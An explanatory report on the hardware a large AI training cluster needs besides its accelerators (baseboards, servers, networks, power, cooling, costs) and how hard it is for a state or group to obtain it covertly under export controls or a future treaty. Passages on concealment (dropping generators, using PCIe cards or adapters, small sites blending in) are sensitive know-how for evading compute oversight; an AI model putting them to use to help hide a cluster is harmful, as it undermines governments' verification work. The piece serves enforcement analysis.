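# The hardware an AI training cluster needs besides its accelerators, and whether it can be obtained covertly

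## What does a training cluster contain besides its accelerators?

An AI training cluster is a group of computers that work together on one long calculation, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model performs well on its training data. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, or AI chips, the best known of which are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Large models take very many accelerators to train. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator released in 2022.

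Governments that try to slow a rival's AI work have targeted accelerators first. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones, above all to China, though smugglers have moved some there anyway. Proposals for international limits on AI usually count accelerators too. But accelerators also need boards, servers, a network, a great deal of electricity and cooling, and many different firms make this equipment. Whether someone with illicit accelerators can build a large cluster depends partly on this other equipment, only some of which is ordinary.

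### From the chip to the rack

An accelerator comes either as a PCIe card, which fits a standard expansion slot in an ordinary server, or as a module that plugs only into a special board (Nvidia's format is SXM). Both types have their own fast memory beside the processor. Nvidia's Rubin, the 2026 generation, has 288 gigabytes. A frontier model and its working data do not fit in this memory, so developers have to split the model across many accelerators and keep them synchronized during training.

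Accelerator modules sit on a baseboard, usually eight at a time, and depend on it for power and for their connections to each other. On Nvidia's version, the HGX, copper tracks in the board connect eight H100s to four switch chips (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024, *GB200 Hardware Architecture*).

The baseboard sits inside a server. An H100 server has two general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, prepare the training data and hand work to the accelerators. It also has main memory, solid-state drives and network cards. If the storage is too slow, the accelerators sit idle between batches of data. Storage also holds checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved periodically so that a run can restart after a crash. A management controller reports temperatures and fan speeds and lets staff reinstall software remotely, which matters in a cluster of thousands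 of machines because some are always broken.

In Nvidia's newer designs, the whole rack works as one machine. The GB200 NVL72, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, has 18 trays of accelerators and CPUs and nine trays of switches, and its 72 accelerators share one very fast network. That network runs over 5,184 copper cables at the back of the rack, and Patel and colleagues explain why it needs so many. Each accelerator sends 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) a second. A pair of copper wires carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, so each accelerator needs 36 pairs to send and 36 to receive, and each pair has its own cable. Optical links would have needed 648 transceivers (plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back) and about 19 more kilowatts per rack. Copper is cheaper and more reliable, but at these speeds it reaches only a short distance, which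 is the main reason the fastest network usually doesn't extend beyond one rack.

### Two networks, and why both matter

The scale-up network is the set of fast links inside one server or rack, and the slower scale-out network joins servers or racks to each other. On Nvidia equipment, the scale-up network consists of NVLink, the links, and NVSwitch, the chips that connect them. The scale-out network uses either InfiniBand, which Nvidia mainly supplies, or Ethernet, for which many firms make equipment. A cluster also has an ordinary network for storage and outside connections, and a fourth, slow one for the management controllers.

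Training relies on the scale-up and scale-out networks because it proceeds in steps. In each step, every accelerator computes its share of the corrections to the model, and the accelerators must combine their results before the next step can begin. When a model is spread over several chips, the chips also have to exchange intermediate results during the step. A slow link anywhere delays the whole group. Developers therefore put the heaviest exchanges on the scale-up network and the rest on the scale-out network.

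Each accelerator in Nvidia's 2025 rack, the GB300 NVL72, has 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth in each direction over NVLink, nine times the 100 gigabytes a second (800 gigabits) it has over the scale-out network. Patel and colleagues say the difference is usually eight to ten times.

For its 2026 rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia lists 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 terabytes a second of networking bandwidth per accelerator. It says the networking figure is the sum of both directions but doesn't say whether the NVLink figure is. If it is, NVLink bandwidth is a little under seven times networking bandwidth. The networking figure also seems to include more than the scale-out network. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give each accelerator 1.6 terabits a second of scale-out capacity, or 0.4 terabytes a second counting both directions. The remaining 0.05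 matches a quarter share of the separate 800-gigabit card that connects each four-accelerator tray to storage and the outside.

The physical parts of the scale-out network are the network cards in the servers, the switches that forward traffic between them, and the cables. The cables can be copper over short distances, but longer ones are optical fibre with a transceiver at each end. Transceivers are a common source of trouble, and Chu and colleagues note that a large cluster is certain to have some links dropping out and coming back at any given time. The number of switches and transceivers depends on the size of the cluster and how much bandwidth its training run needs.

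### Power, cooling and the building

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, from the grid or from gas turbines next door, and is reduced to about one volt inside the chip. Substations and transformers make the first reductions. In the Vera Rubin rack, power shelves convert alternating current at 415 to 480 volts into direct current at 50 volts, and converters on the boards lower the voltage in two more steps. Batteries (uninterruptible power supplies) cover short power failures, and generators, typically diesel, cover longer ones.

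The intermediate voltage is higher than it used to be because the loss in a conductor grows with the square of the current. A Rubin board draws about 4,800 watts, which requires 96 amperes at 50 volts or 400 amperes at 12 volts. Supplying it at 12 volts would therefore waste about 17 times as much power in the same conductor ((400/96)² ≈ 17).

A covert buyer could leave out the batteries and generators. A power cut would then stop the training run, which would later resume from its last checkpoint, losing the work done since. The site would still need transformers and power conversion equipment.

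Accelerators account for less than half of a training cluster's electricity use. Epoch AI estimates the power of the whole installation by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, which covers the rest of the servers, the network, cooling and other losses.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down or shuts off. A rack of ordinary servers uses up to 12 kilowatts and an air-cooled rack of H100s about 40, according to Patel and colleagues, while a GB200 NVL72 uses about 120. Air can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers it to the building's water. This unit is a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that today serves around ten GB200 racks. The Vera Rubin rack draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, and its compute trays have no fans.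 Older accelerators are easier to cool.

Most operators then remove the heat from the building with chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Vera Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, which is warm enough for some sites to use simpler outdoor coolers instead. Chu and colleagues estimate that these cost about $0.2 million per megawatt, compared with $0.5 million for chillers. Both kinds of equipment stand outdoors, and Epoch AI considers gigawatt-scale sites hard to hide because their rows of cooling units are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute finds data centres from above, also lists backup generators among the signs that distinguish such a site from a warehouse or a factory. The argument is weaker for a site of a few megawatts, because its cooling equipment would look much like that of many other industrial buildings.

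A large training site is also a large construction project. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025 and was expected to take around two years to build. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster faster, in 122 days.

### What the parts cost

The investment firm Bernstein estimated that a data centre full of GB200 NVL72 racks costs about $35 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Investing.com reported the breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

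| Part | Share of construction and equipment cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 39% |
| Networking, all parts | about 13% |
| – switches alone | about 3% |
| – network cards, data-processing cards and copper cabling | 2–3% each |
| CPUs | about 3% |
| Storage | 1–1.5% |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | close to a third |
| – generators and turbines | about 6% |
| – transformers | about 5% |
| – uninterruptible power supplies | about 4% |
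| Cooling | about 4% |

These items do not add up to 100%, and the report does not make clear whether the mechanical and electrical third includes cooling. Nvidia's figure for a gigawatt is higher, at $50–60 billion, which Bernstein attributes to Nvidia looking ahead to later, more expensive generations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its figure per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is closer to $30 billion, not far from Bernstein's estimate.

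The building and its power equipment also last longer than the computers. Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly costs by charging 24% of the price of servers and networks each year, but only 13% for the facility. At those rates, the $14 billion spent outside the computing hardware makes up about a fifth of the yearly cost, compared with almost a third of the initial outlay when added to the $30 billion for the hardware itself. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate models. Still, it suggests that a buyer who has built one hidden site can spread its cost over more than one generation of accelerators.

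Accelerators account for about half the cost of a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that a Vera Rubin rack costs large cloud companies $7.8 million. In that estimate, the rack's 72 accelerators cost $55,000 each, or just under $4 million in total, and its memory costs about $2 million. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million for the same rack. The bank expects memory prices to keep rising.

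A part's price is a poor guide to how hard it is to get. Switches account for about 3% of Bernstein's total cost, but without them the servers would not be connected into a cluster.

### Why it matters for enforcement

How hard it is to hide a training cluster depends partly on how hard it is to get the parts other than accelerators covertly. Suppose an inspector learns that 50,000 accelerators are missing. If a covert buyer can get everything else on the open market without attracting notice, the inspector has to assume that all 50,000 could be working together on one training run. If some of the other parts are scarce or easy to trace, some of the accelerators may be in storage or running in groups too small to train a large model, and the inspector could also search for those parts.

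American regulators already use infrastructure as evidence, though in a different way. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes guidance that the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued in May 2025. The bureau told sellers to be wary if a customer's data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it is ordering, because the chips may be going somewhere else. According to the guidance, data centres that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers containing such chips also deserve extra scrutiny, because they could give a forbidden user a lot of computing power. At the GB200's 123.6 kilowatts a rack, 10 megawatts would power about 80 racks, or 5,800 accelerators.

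How much the other parts hinder a covert buyer depends on who the buyer is, and three cases differ enough to keep apart.

Among states with a large electronics industry, China is the documented case. Such a state can make many of the parts itself or buy them from domestic firms that have no reason to report the sale. Its government controls the land, the grid and the customs service. It has to hide from foreign suppliers and foreign intelligence services, and under a future agreement it might have to hide from inspectors too. National electricity use is unlikely to reveal a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre in its records, a planned 3.3-gigawatt Microsoft site, would take about 0.25% of China's generating capacity.

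**A state without such an industry** also controls its own territory, but it has to import nearly everything, so each purchase leaves a record with a foreign firm. Its grid may also be small. The same 3.3-gigawatt site would take about 9% of generating capacity in a country the size of the United Kingdom, and a government probably could not hide that from anyone who studies its power sector.

**A firm or group acting against its own government** matters mainly if governments restrict AI development at home, by their own laws or under a treaty. It may be able to buy switches and transformers as easily as any other company in its country, but it doesn't control the utility that supplies its power or the officials who approve its building. It also has to trust its builders and staff. Epoch AI points out that a gigawatt-scale site brings in thousands of construction workers from several organisations,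 which makes vetting them hard even for companies that are hiding nothing from the state.

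## Can a loose accelerator run without the board and server made for it?

What else a covert buyer needs depends on the form in which its accelerators arrive. Manufacturers sell them in four forms.

| Form | What it still needs | Who makes that | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe card | A server with free slots and strong airflow, plus bridges if the buyer wants NVLink | Many server makers; Nvidia for the bridges | Without airflow the card overheats; without bridges it has only the bandwidth of its slot |
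| Module (SXM) | A baseboard of the same generation, and a server around it | Nvidia, in most cases | The module has no power and no connections |
| Baseboard with eight modules | CPUs, memory, network cards, power supplies and a cooled case | Many server makers | Nothing can start the accelerators |
| Rack-scale system | A large power feed, coolant and a strong floor | Makers of electrical and cooling equipment, and builders | The rack cannot run |

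Nvidia sold the H100 as both a card and a module, so it is the easiest chip to compare across forms. The rack examples here are the GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72.

### PCIe cards fit ordinary servers

A PCIe card draws power from its expansion slot and from a cable to the server's power supply, and it exchanges data with the CPU through the slot. Storage and network cards use the same kind of slot, so the server does not have to follow an Nvidia design. *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU*, a 2024 product guide from Lenovo Press, lists nine Lenovo server models that accept the 80-gigabyte H100 card. Two hold eight cards, and the other seven hold two to four.

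The H100 card has a heatsink but no fan, so it works only in a case designed to cool it, according to Puget Systems, a company that builds workstations. That rules out an ordinary desktop computer, but servers with enough airflow are a standard product.

Cards can also be connected directly to each other, which is faster than using the slot. Three small bridges link two neighbouring H100 cards over NVLink at 600 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 through the slot (both figures add the two directions together). The H100's bridges join cards only in pairs, but for the H200, the next model, Nvidia also offers a bridge that joins four cards and gives each of them 900 gigabytes a second. The four then have 564 gigabytes of fast memory between them, which Nvidia says is three times as much as a bridged pair of H100s has. Without bridges, the cards still work, but all their traffic goes through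 the slots.

The card is a weaker accelerator than the module. Nvidia rates the 80-gigabyte H100 card at 1,513 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, or 76% of the module's 1,979. (Both ratings assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so the ratio is more useful than the absolute numbers.) The card's memory bandwidth is 60% of the module's. The card's arithmetic is slower partly because it has 456 of the units that do matrix arithmetic, while the module has 528, according to Lenovo Press' guide. The card also has to stay within 350 watts, while the module can draw 700. Nvidia rates a later version of the card, the H100 NVL, at 84% of the module's arithmetic speed, with slightly more memory bandwidth than the module.

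The gap was smaller one generation earlier. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces PCIe A100 Accelerator* put the A100 card at about 90% of the A100 module's speed on work that needs only one accelerator.

Going by the H100's rated figures, cards use about 35% less power than modules for the same amount of arithmetic, counting only the accelerators. This could matter to a buyer who wants to keep a site's electricity use low, although cards need more servers and more network connections.

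### Modules depend on the baseboard

An SXM module draws power and exchanges data through connectors on its underside, which plug into the baseboard. It has no slot connector and no socket for a power cable. The baseboard supplies up to 700 watts to each H100 module, or 5.6 kilowatts for eight, and links each module to the server's CPUs. The socket also changes between generations. Wikipedia's *SXM (socket)* lists SXM4 for the A100's generation and SXM5 for the H100's, so a buyer cannot reuse an old baseboard for newer modules.

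The cooling is specific to the assembly too. The server review site ServeTheHome took apart a machine from the Chinese manufacturer Inspur that held eight A100 modules. Upgraded heatsinks covered the accelerators and the assembly's other components, and a guide directed air through the assembly. Someone who mounts a module elsewhere has to provide equivalent cooling, since each module gives off as much heat as a small electric heater.

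The links between modules are harder to replace. Each H100 has 18 NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. On the eight-module baseboard, these run to four NVSwitch chips, with four links to each of two chips and five to each of the other two (Nvidia 2019, revised September 2026). The switches let any module communicate with any other at its full 900 gigabytes a second.

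Nvidia also makes a four-module H100 board without switch chips. Each module connects directly to the other three, with six of its 18 links going to each, so every pair gets 300 gigabytes a second. Without switch chips, a module can't redirect the six links that lead to an idle neighbour. If a designer wired eight modules this way, each module could give only two links, or 100 gigabytes a second, to each of its seven neighbours. That is less than a single PCIe slot provides, although all seven connections could work at once.

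Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the accelerators AMD and Intel then sold connected directly to one another without a switch, which reduced the bandwidth between them.

The switched baseboard also needs its own software, a program called Fabric Manager that sets up the routes between the modules and watches the links for errors. When it isn't running on a machine with eight H100 modules, multi-accelerator jobs fail to start, according to *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?*, a help page from DigitalOcean, which rents such machines. In the page's example error, CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia accelerators, does not initialise, so programs cannot use even one of the eight. Only eight-module systems need Fabric Manager, according to Lenovo's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Install on RHEL 9.5*, so a server full of PCIe cards runs without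 it.

Installing Fabric Manager is routine for a buyer with a complete baseboard, because Nvidia distributes it through its public software repository. The software is more of a problem for anyone building a substitute baseboard. On Blackwell-generation boards, the server reaches the switch chips through an extra device that has the same hardware as one of Nvidia's network cards. Nvidia writes identifying data into this device at the factory, and the startup software looks for that data. A substitute board with switches would have to work with this software and would also need the switch chips, which only Nvidia makes.

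### Eight modules compared with eight cards

This table uses datasheet figures to compare a server with eight H100 modules on a baseboard with one that has eight 80-gigabyte H100 cards in bridged pairs. The bandwidths are totals for both directions.

| | Eight modules | Eight cards |
|---|---|---|
| Between two bridged neighbours | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Between any other two accelerators | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s at most |
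| Between one half of the server and the other | 3,600 GB/s | 512 GB/s at most |
| 16-bit arithmetic per accelerator (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 1,513 |
| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 3.35 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Maximum power per accelerator | 700 W | 350 W |

The third row shows bisection bandwidth, which is how much data the whole group can exchange when all the accelerators are sending at once, as happens in training. For the cards, the calculation puts two bridged pairs in each half of the group. Data crossing between the halves has to go through four slots on each side, so the total is 4 × 128 = 512. The modules have seven times as much.

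A module can send 450 gigabytes a second in one direction, so it takes about 22 milliseconds to send 10 gigabytes to another accelerator. A card that uses its slot sends at most 64 gigabytes a second, so the same transfer takes at least 156 milliseconds. It may take longer in practice because the cards share the server's internal PCIe connections with each other and with the network cards.

The gap may be wider in practice for the all-reduce, a common operation in which all the accelerators add up their results and each receives the total. The NVSwitch chips do some of the adding, so the modules have less data to send. PCIe has no comparable feature. Nvidia says that the effective bandwidth for all-reduces on the H100 baseboard is three times that on the A100 baseboard. The H100's links are only 1.5 times as fast, so the switches seem to account for the other factor of two.

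Developers can reduce the loss by splitting the model so that the heaviest data exchanges stay within a bridged pair of cards. Four-way bridges extend this to groups of four, but in an H200 server with two such groups, data still has to pass between the groups through the slots.

### Adapters and other carrier boards

A few people have run modules without Nvidia's baseboard. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* describes a YouTuber who paid about $100 for a V100 module, an accelerator several generations old. He put it into a standard slot using an adapter that cost about the same, and it did well at inference, which means running models that have already been trained. His V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of an H100's.

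Something similar may exist for the H100. Zuhair reported in *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs* that a Chinese-designed adapter for H100 modules had appeared online and might make them usable in conventional motherboards. This report is weaker evidence than a test.

An adapter of this kind can provide power and a PCIe connection to one module. It can't connect that module to others by NVLink, because each module sits alone on its own board. A server full of adapted modules could therefore move at most 128 gigabytes a second between any two accelerators, without even the bridges that connect pairs of cards. Each module could still do useful work on its own, such as running a model that fits in its memory, and a group could train jointly over the PCIe slots.

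Larger third-party boards that hold several modules also exist, according to Wikipedia's article, though most server makers use Nvidia's prebuilt boards. An outsider could more plausibly build a board with four directly linked modules, like Nvidia's own small board, than one with eight modules and switches, because the smaller design needs no NVSwitch chips. The builder would still have to know how Nvidia uses the connectors and get the links to start.

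Demand for such boards is probably limited, because modules are rarely sold without a baseboard. Lenovo Press' catalogue has no entry for a single H100 module. It lists boards with four or eight modules mounted, which Lenovo supplies only as part of a server configured to order. Someone who obtains H100 modules outside official channels will often get the baseboard too, and loose modules are more likely to be spares or to come from dismantled machines.

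### The server around a baseboard

A baseboard with its eight modules still can't compute alone, because the accelerators need a CPU to start them and give them work. Nvidia's complete server, the DGX H100, adds two Intel CPUs, two terabytes of main memory, eight network cards for the cluster and more for storage. Nvidia lists its maximum power draw as 10.2 kilowatts, of which the eight modules account for at most 5.6.

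Most of the server is conventional equipment. The baseboard connects to the rest of the machine through eight ordinary PCIe links, and the CPUs are the same kind that other servers use. The mechanical and electrical design is unusual, because the case must supply several kilowatts to one board and remove the heat. Lenovo has two models that accept the eight-module board and nine that accept the PCIe card. A state with a server industry could probably make a suitable case. A small group that had baseboards but no servers would find making one harder than buying a PCIe server.

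Nvidia still supports this format. The company says its current baseboards each carry eight Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra or Rubin modules, and that the Rubin version works with either Nvidia's own CPU or ordinary ones. Buyers of the latest accelerators can therefore still avoid a full rack.

### Inside the NVL72

The GB200 NVL72 has no baseboard that someone could remove and install elsewhere. Each compute tray contains two boards, each with one Nvidia Grace CPU and two Blackwell accelerators. Each switch tray holds two NVSwitch chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*, which reports on an Nvidia briefing, gives the order as ten compute trays, nine switch trays, and the other eight compute trays. With the switches in the middle, no cable has to run the full height of the rack.

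Each accelerator has 18 NVLink connections, one for each switch chip in the rack, and each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each accelerator. Any accelerator can therefore reach any other through a single switch chip. Nvidia gives each accelerator's NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions, which is twice the H100's. The rack's 5,184 copper cables sit in cartridges at the back, and a tray plugs into them when a technician slides it in.

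The rack also has its own power system. Nvidia's *Hardware*, a page of the manual for its version of the machine, describes eight 33-kilowatt power shelves. They feed a bus bar, a thick metal conductor at the back from which every tray draws power. Together the shelves could supply 264 kilowatts, but the rack uses only about 120, so half of them are spare and can take over if others fail. According to Patel and colleagues, a separate board inside each tray lowers the voltage to 12 volts, and each accelerator board draws about 2,700 watts.

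In a compute tray, liquid cools only the CPUs and accelerators, and fans cool the other parts, including storage and network cards. The newer GB300 rack is similar. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 118 kilowatts of heat removed by liquid and 18 by air. The air-cooled part alone is more heat than a whole rack of ordinary servers gives off.

A site without a cooling tower or water supply can still use one of these racks. Supermicro (2025) offers units that transfer heat from the coolant to the air, with capacities of 180 and 240 kilowatts, enough for one rack. The building then has to get rid of the warm air.

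The weight is also too much for a standard raised floor, which carries about 1,000 kilograms per square metre. *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, by Introl, a contractor that installs such equipment, gives a rack's weight as about 1,500 kilograms on 0.8 square metres of floor, or 1,875 kilograms per square metre. Many sites therefore place the racks on reinforced concrete. Nvidia's chief executive has cited the bulk of these systems as a reason to doubt that anyone smuggles them. The journalist Steve Burke replied on ChinaTalk that a rack fits in a crate.

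Nvidia also designed a version for buildings that cannot power or cool a 120-kilowatt rack. It spreads the 72 accelerators over two neighbouring racks of about 66 kilowatts each. According to Patel and colleagues, this version needs twice as many switch chips and expensive cables between the racks, and uses about 10 kilowatts more power.

### Why the trays are of little use alone

A buyer who gets compute trays without the rest of the rack can't move the accelerators into another server, because they share a circuit board with the Grace CPU. The buyer has to run the whole tray, which has no power supply that accepts mains electricity. The tray also needs coolant at the right flow and pressure, because the accelerators have no heatsinks that a fan could cool.

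An engineering firm could solve both of those problems. Losing the NVLink connections is a larger problem. They all end in connectors at the back of the tray, and the switch chips that would join them are in separate switch trays, which also run the software that sets up the links. Without the switch trays, a compute tray is at best a server with four accelerators that communicate through their CPUs or network cards.

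The network cards in the GB200 tray provide each accelerator with 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second in each direction, while NVLink provides 900 gigabytes. The route through the CPUs is faster than the network cards. Patel and colleagues give 450 gigabytes a second in each direction between a CPU and its accelerators, and 300 between the two boards in a tray. Four accelerators might therefore work together tolerably well. To connect more than four, a buyer would have only the scale-out network, and would have paid for the design without getting its main advantage over an eight-module server, which is the large group of accelerators it connects.

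### From missing accelerators to training servers

These differences change what an inspector should conclude from a gap in the records. If 50,000 missing Blackwell accelerators are in NVL72 trays, they fill 12,500 compute trays. To use them as Nvidia intended, the buyer also needs about 6,250 switch trays, and the racks, cable cartridges and power shelves for almost 700 systems. Nvidia and its partners normally deliver all of this together. The missing equipment is then either complete racks, which can train a large model at full speed, or trays that are of little use for that purpose.

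A buyer with 50,000 loose H100 modules would need 6,250 empty baseboards to run them in groups of eight. If it can't get them, it can run the modules singly on adapters, but their training capacity will be well below what their number suggests. If the modules are already on baseboards, the buyer needs 6,250 servers to put them in, and with those it loses nothing compared with a lawful customer.

PCIe cards are the only form of accelerator that a buyer can use with only general-purpose servers. Fifty thousand of the 80-gigabyte H100 cards would match the arithmetic throughput of about 38,000 H100 modules, and would need 6,250 eight-slot servers or several times as many smaller ones. But the two halves of each server can exchange data at no more than a seventh of the baseboard's rate. A Chinese company has nonetheless run a cluster of 10,000 PCIe cards, so a shortage of baseboards does not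 by itself prevent large-scale training. How much the lower bandwidth slows a training run depends on the model's size and how its developers divide the work.

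## How much network does a large training run need?

How much network a training run needs depends on how its developers divide the work among the accelerators. They have three main methods, and according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), an overview of the traffic that AI training generates, large runs often combine them. The methods differ greatly in how much data the accelerators must exchange, so only some of the traffic can cross a slower network.

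### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and works on different training data. Each copy calculates its own gradient, a list with one correction for every parameter. Once per training step, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same change and stay identical.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model across accelerators. A language model is a stack of similar layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces a new list of the same length, known as the model's width. One accelerator can compute the first ten layers and send the activations to another, which computes the next ten. When the calculation runs backwards to find the gradient, lists of the same size travel the other way.

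A pipeline's weakness is that its stages are idle for part of each step. The last stage has no work until the first data arrives, and the first stage has none while the later stages process the last data. To shorten this idle time, developers split the data for each step into small batches and send them through in quick succession. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives the idle time as (p − 1)/m of the computing time, where p is the number of stages and m the number of small batches. With eight stages and 32 batches, that is 22%.

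Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrix multiplications across several accelerators, which must add their parts together before any of them has a usable result. In the scheme that Narayanan and colleagues used, the accelerators do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Averaging gradients and adding partial results are both all-reduces, which are commonly carried out by passing data around a ring. Suppose eight accelerators each hold a list of numbers and all of them need the total of the eight lists. Each cuts its list into eight pieces and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the result on. After seven such moves, every accelerator holds the finished total for one piece. Seven more moves carry the finished pieces around the ring to every accelerator. Each accelerator has then sent 14 pieces, or 1.75 times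 the length of its list, and this factor approaches two in larger groups.

### One pass on eight H100s

One example is a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. It is dense, meaning every token uses every parameter. Eight H100 modules on one baseboard split it by tensor parallelism and process 8,192 tokens in one forward and backward pass.

The activations for one layer are 8,192 × 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or 134 megabytes. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends 1.75 times that, about 235 megabytes. With four all-reduces in each of 80 layers, each accelerator sends 75 gigabytes in total. NVLink carries 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, so the exchange takes about 0.17 seconds. Over a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, it would take 1.5 seconds.

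The computing takes about as long as that slower exchange. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 8,192 tokens, that comes to 3.4 quadrillion operations, or 430 trillion per accelerator. An H100 module is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, without skipping zeros. At 40% of that speed, the computing takes about 1.1 seconds.

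If the accelerators cannot compute while they wait, NVLink makes the pass 15% longer. The network cards would make it 140% longer, so the eight accelerators would work at less than half speed.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Narayanan and colleagues give the traffic per layer as 8bsh(t − 1)/t numbers, where bs is the number of tokens, h the width and t the number of accelerators, which also gives 75 gigabytes. Many developers save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts six all-reduces per layer when they do. Recomputation raises the traffic to 113 gigabytes and the computing time to about 1.4 seconds, so the network cards would need 2.3 seconds and look slightly worse than without recomputation.

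An efficiency of 40% is also realistic. Narayanan and colleagues reached 44–52% of the rated speed of A100s, including communication time, but they counted recomputation as useful work. Excluding recomputation lowers their figures to 33–39%.

The link speed is the least certain number. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a summary of a book on large-scale training, reports a measured all-reduce speed on such a server of about 370 gigabytes a second, but only about 150 for typical amounts of data. At 150 gigabytes a second, the exchange would take half a second. On the other hand, Nvidia says the NVSwitch chips roughly halve the number of reads and writes by doing additions. Either way, NVLink is several times faster than the network cards.

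Newer accelerators have not changed this balance much. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has 2.3 times the H100's rated speed, at 2,250 trillion operations a second, and twice its NVLink bandwidth.

### What has to cross between servers

Eight H100s probably have too little memory to train this model in practice. Their combined 640 gigabytes could easily hold the parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes, but probably not everything else that the training algorithm stores. A more realistic layout splits the model over 64 accelerators, in eight servers that each hold ten layers. Each accelerator then does an eighth of the computing per pass, which takes 0.14 seconds, and an eighth of the tensor-parallel exchange, so the ratio of computing to exchange stays the same.

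The servers now form a pipeline and pass activations to each other. All eight accelerators in a server hold the same 134 megabytes when they finish a stage, so Narayanan and colleagues had each send only an eighth, and the receiving server reassembled the pieces over NVLink. An accelerator in the middle of the pipeline therefore sends 17 megabytes forward and 17 back in each pass.

Many copies of the 64-accelerator group train side by side and must average their gradients. Each accelerator holds about 1.1 billion parameters, so its share of the gradient is 2.2 gigabytes. In a ring all-reduce among many copies, it sends nearly twice that, or about 4.4 gigabytes. This takes 0.09 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and 3.5 seconds at 10 gigabits a second.

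Suppose each copy makes 32 passes before it exchanges gradients. With 16 copies, or 1,024 accelerators, a step covers about 4.2 million tokens, not far from the 3.1 million in one of Narayanan and colleagues' examples. Each accelerator spends about 4.3 seconds computing per step, and the table shows how much data it sends per step.

| Traffic in one step | Amount sent | NVLink (450 GB/s) | 400 Gb/s network | 10 Gb/s network |
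|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 300 GB | 0.7 s | 6 s | 240 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1.1 GB | 0.002 s | 0.02 s | 0.9 s |
| Data parallelism | 4.4 GB | 0.01 s | 0.09 s | 3.5 s |

Tensor-parallel traffic has to stay on the scale-up network because it is 280 times as large as the pipeline traffic and the accelerators have little else to do while it is being sent. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the same ordering at the company. There, tensor-parallel traffic stays on the fastest links, and computing often has to wait for it. Pipeline traffic can partly overlap with computing. The gradient exchange is large, but most of it can usually run in the background.

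This example needs surprisingly little bandwidth between servers. Each accelerator sends 5.5 gigabytes over the scale-out network in a step of at least 4.3 seconds, an average of at most about 10 gigabits a second. Companies install 400 or 800 gigabits a second per accelerator, partly because the traffic comes in bursts, and a slow burst that does not overlap with computing leaves every accelerator idle. The example also needs relatively little bandwidth because its model is small by current standards and it does plenty of computing between exchanges.

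Adding accelerators without enlarging the step means they spend a smaller share of their time computing. If 16,384 of them shared the same 4.2 million tokens, each copy would compute for only 0.27 seconds before the next exchange of gradients, which would still take 0.09 seconds. Idle time in the pipeline would also be much larger.

*RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, on 128 to 4,096 accelerators with a fixed amount of data per step. It compared servers that had 400 gigabytes a second of network bandwidth (eight 400-gigabit cards) with servers that had half as much. Up to 2,048 accelerators, their speeds were indistinguishable. At 4,096, the best arrangement on the slower network ran 1.64 times slower than the best one on the faster network. These are simulated results for one neural network, but they suggest that a buyer with a few thousand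 accelerators can manage with less bandwidth than a buyer with tens of thousands.

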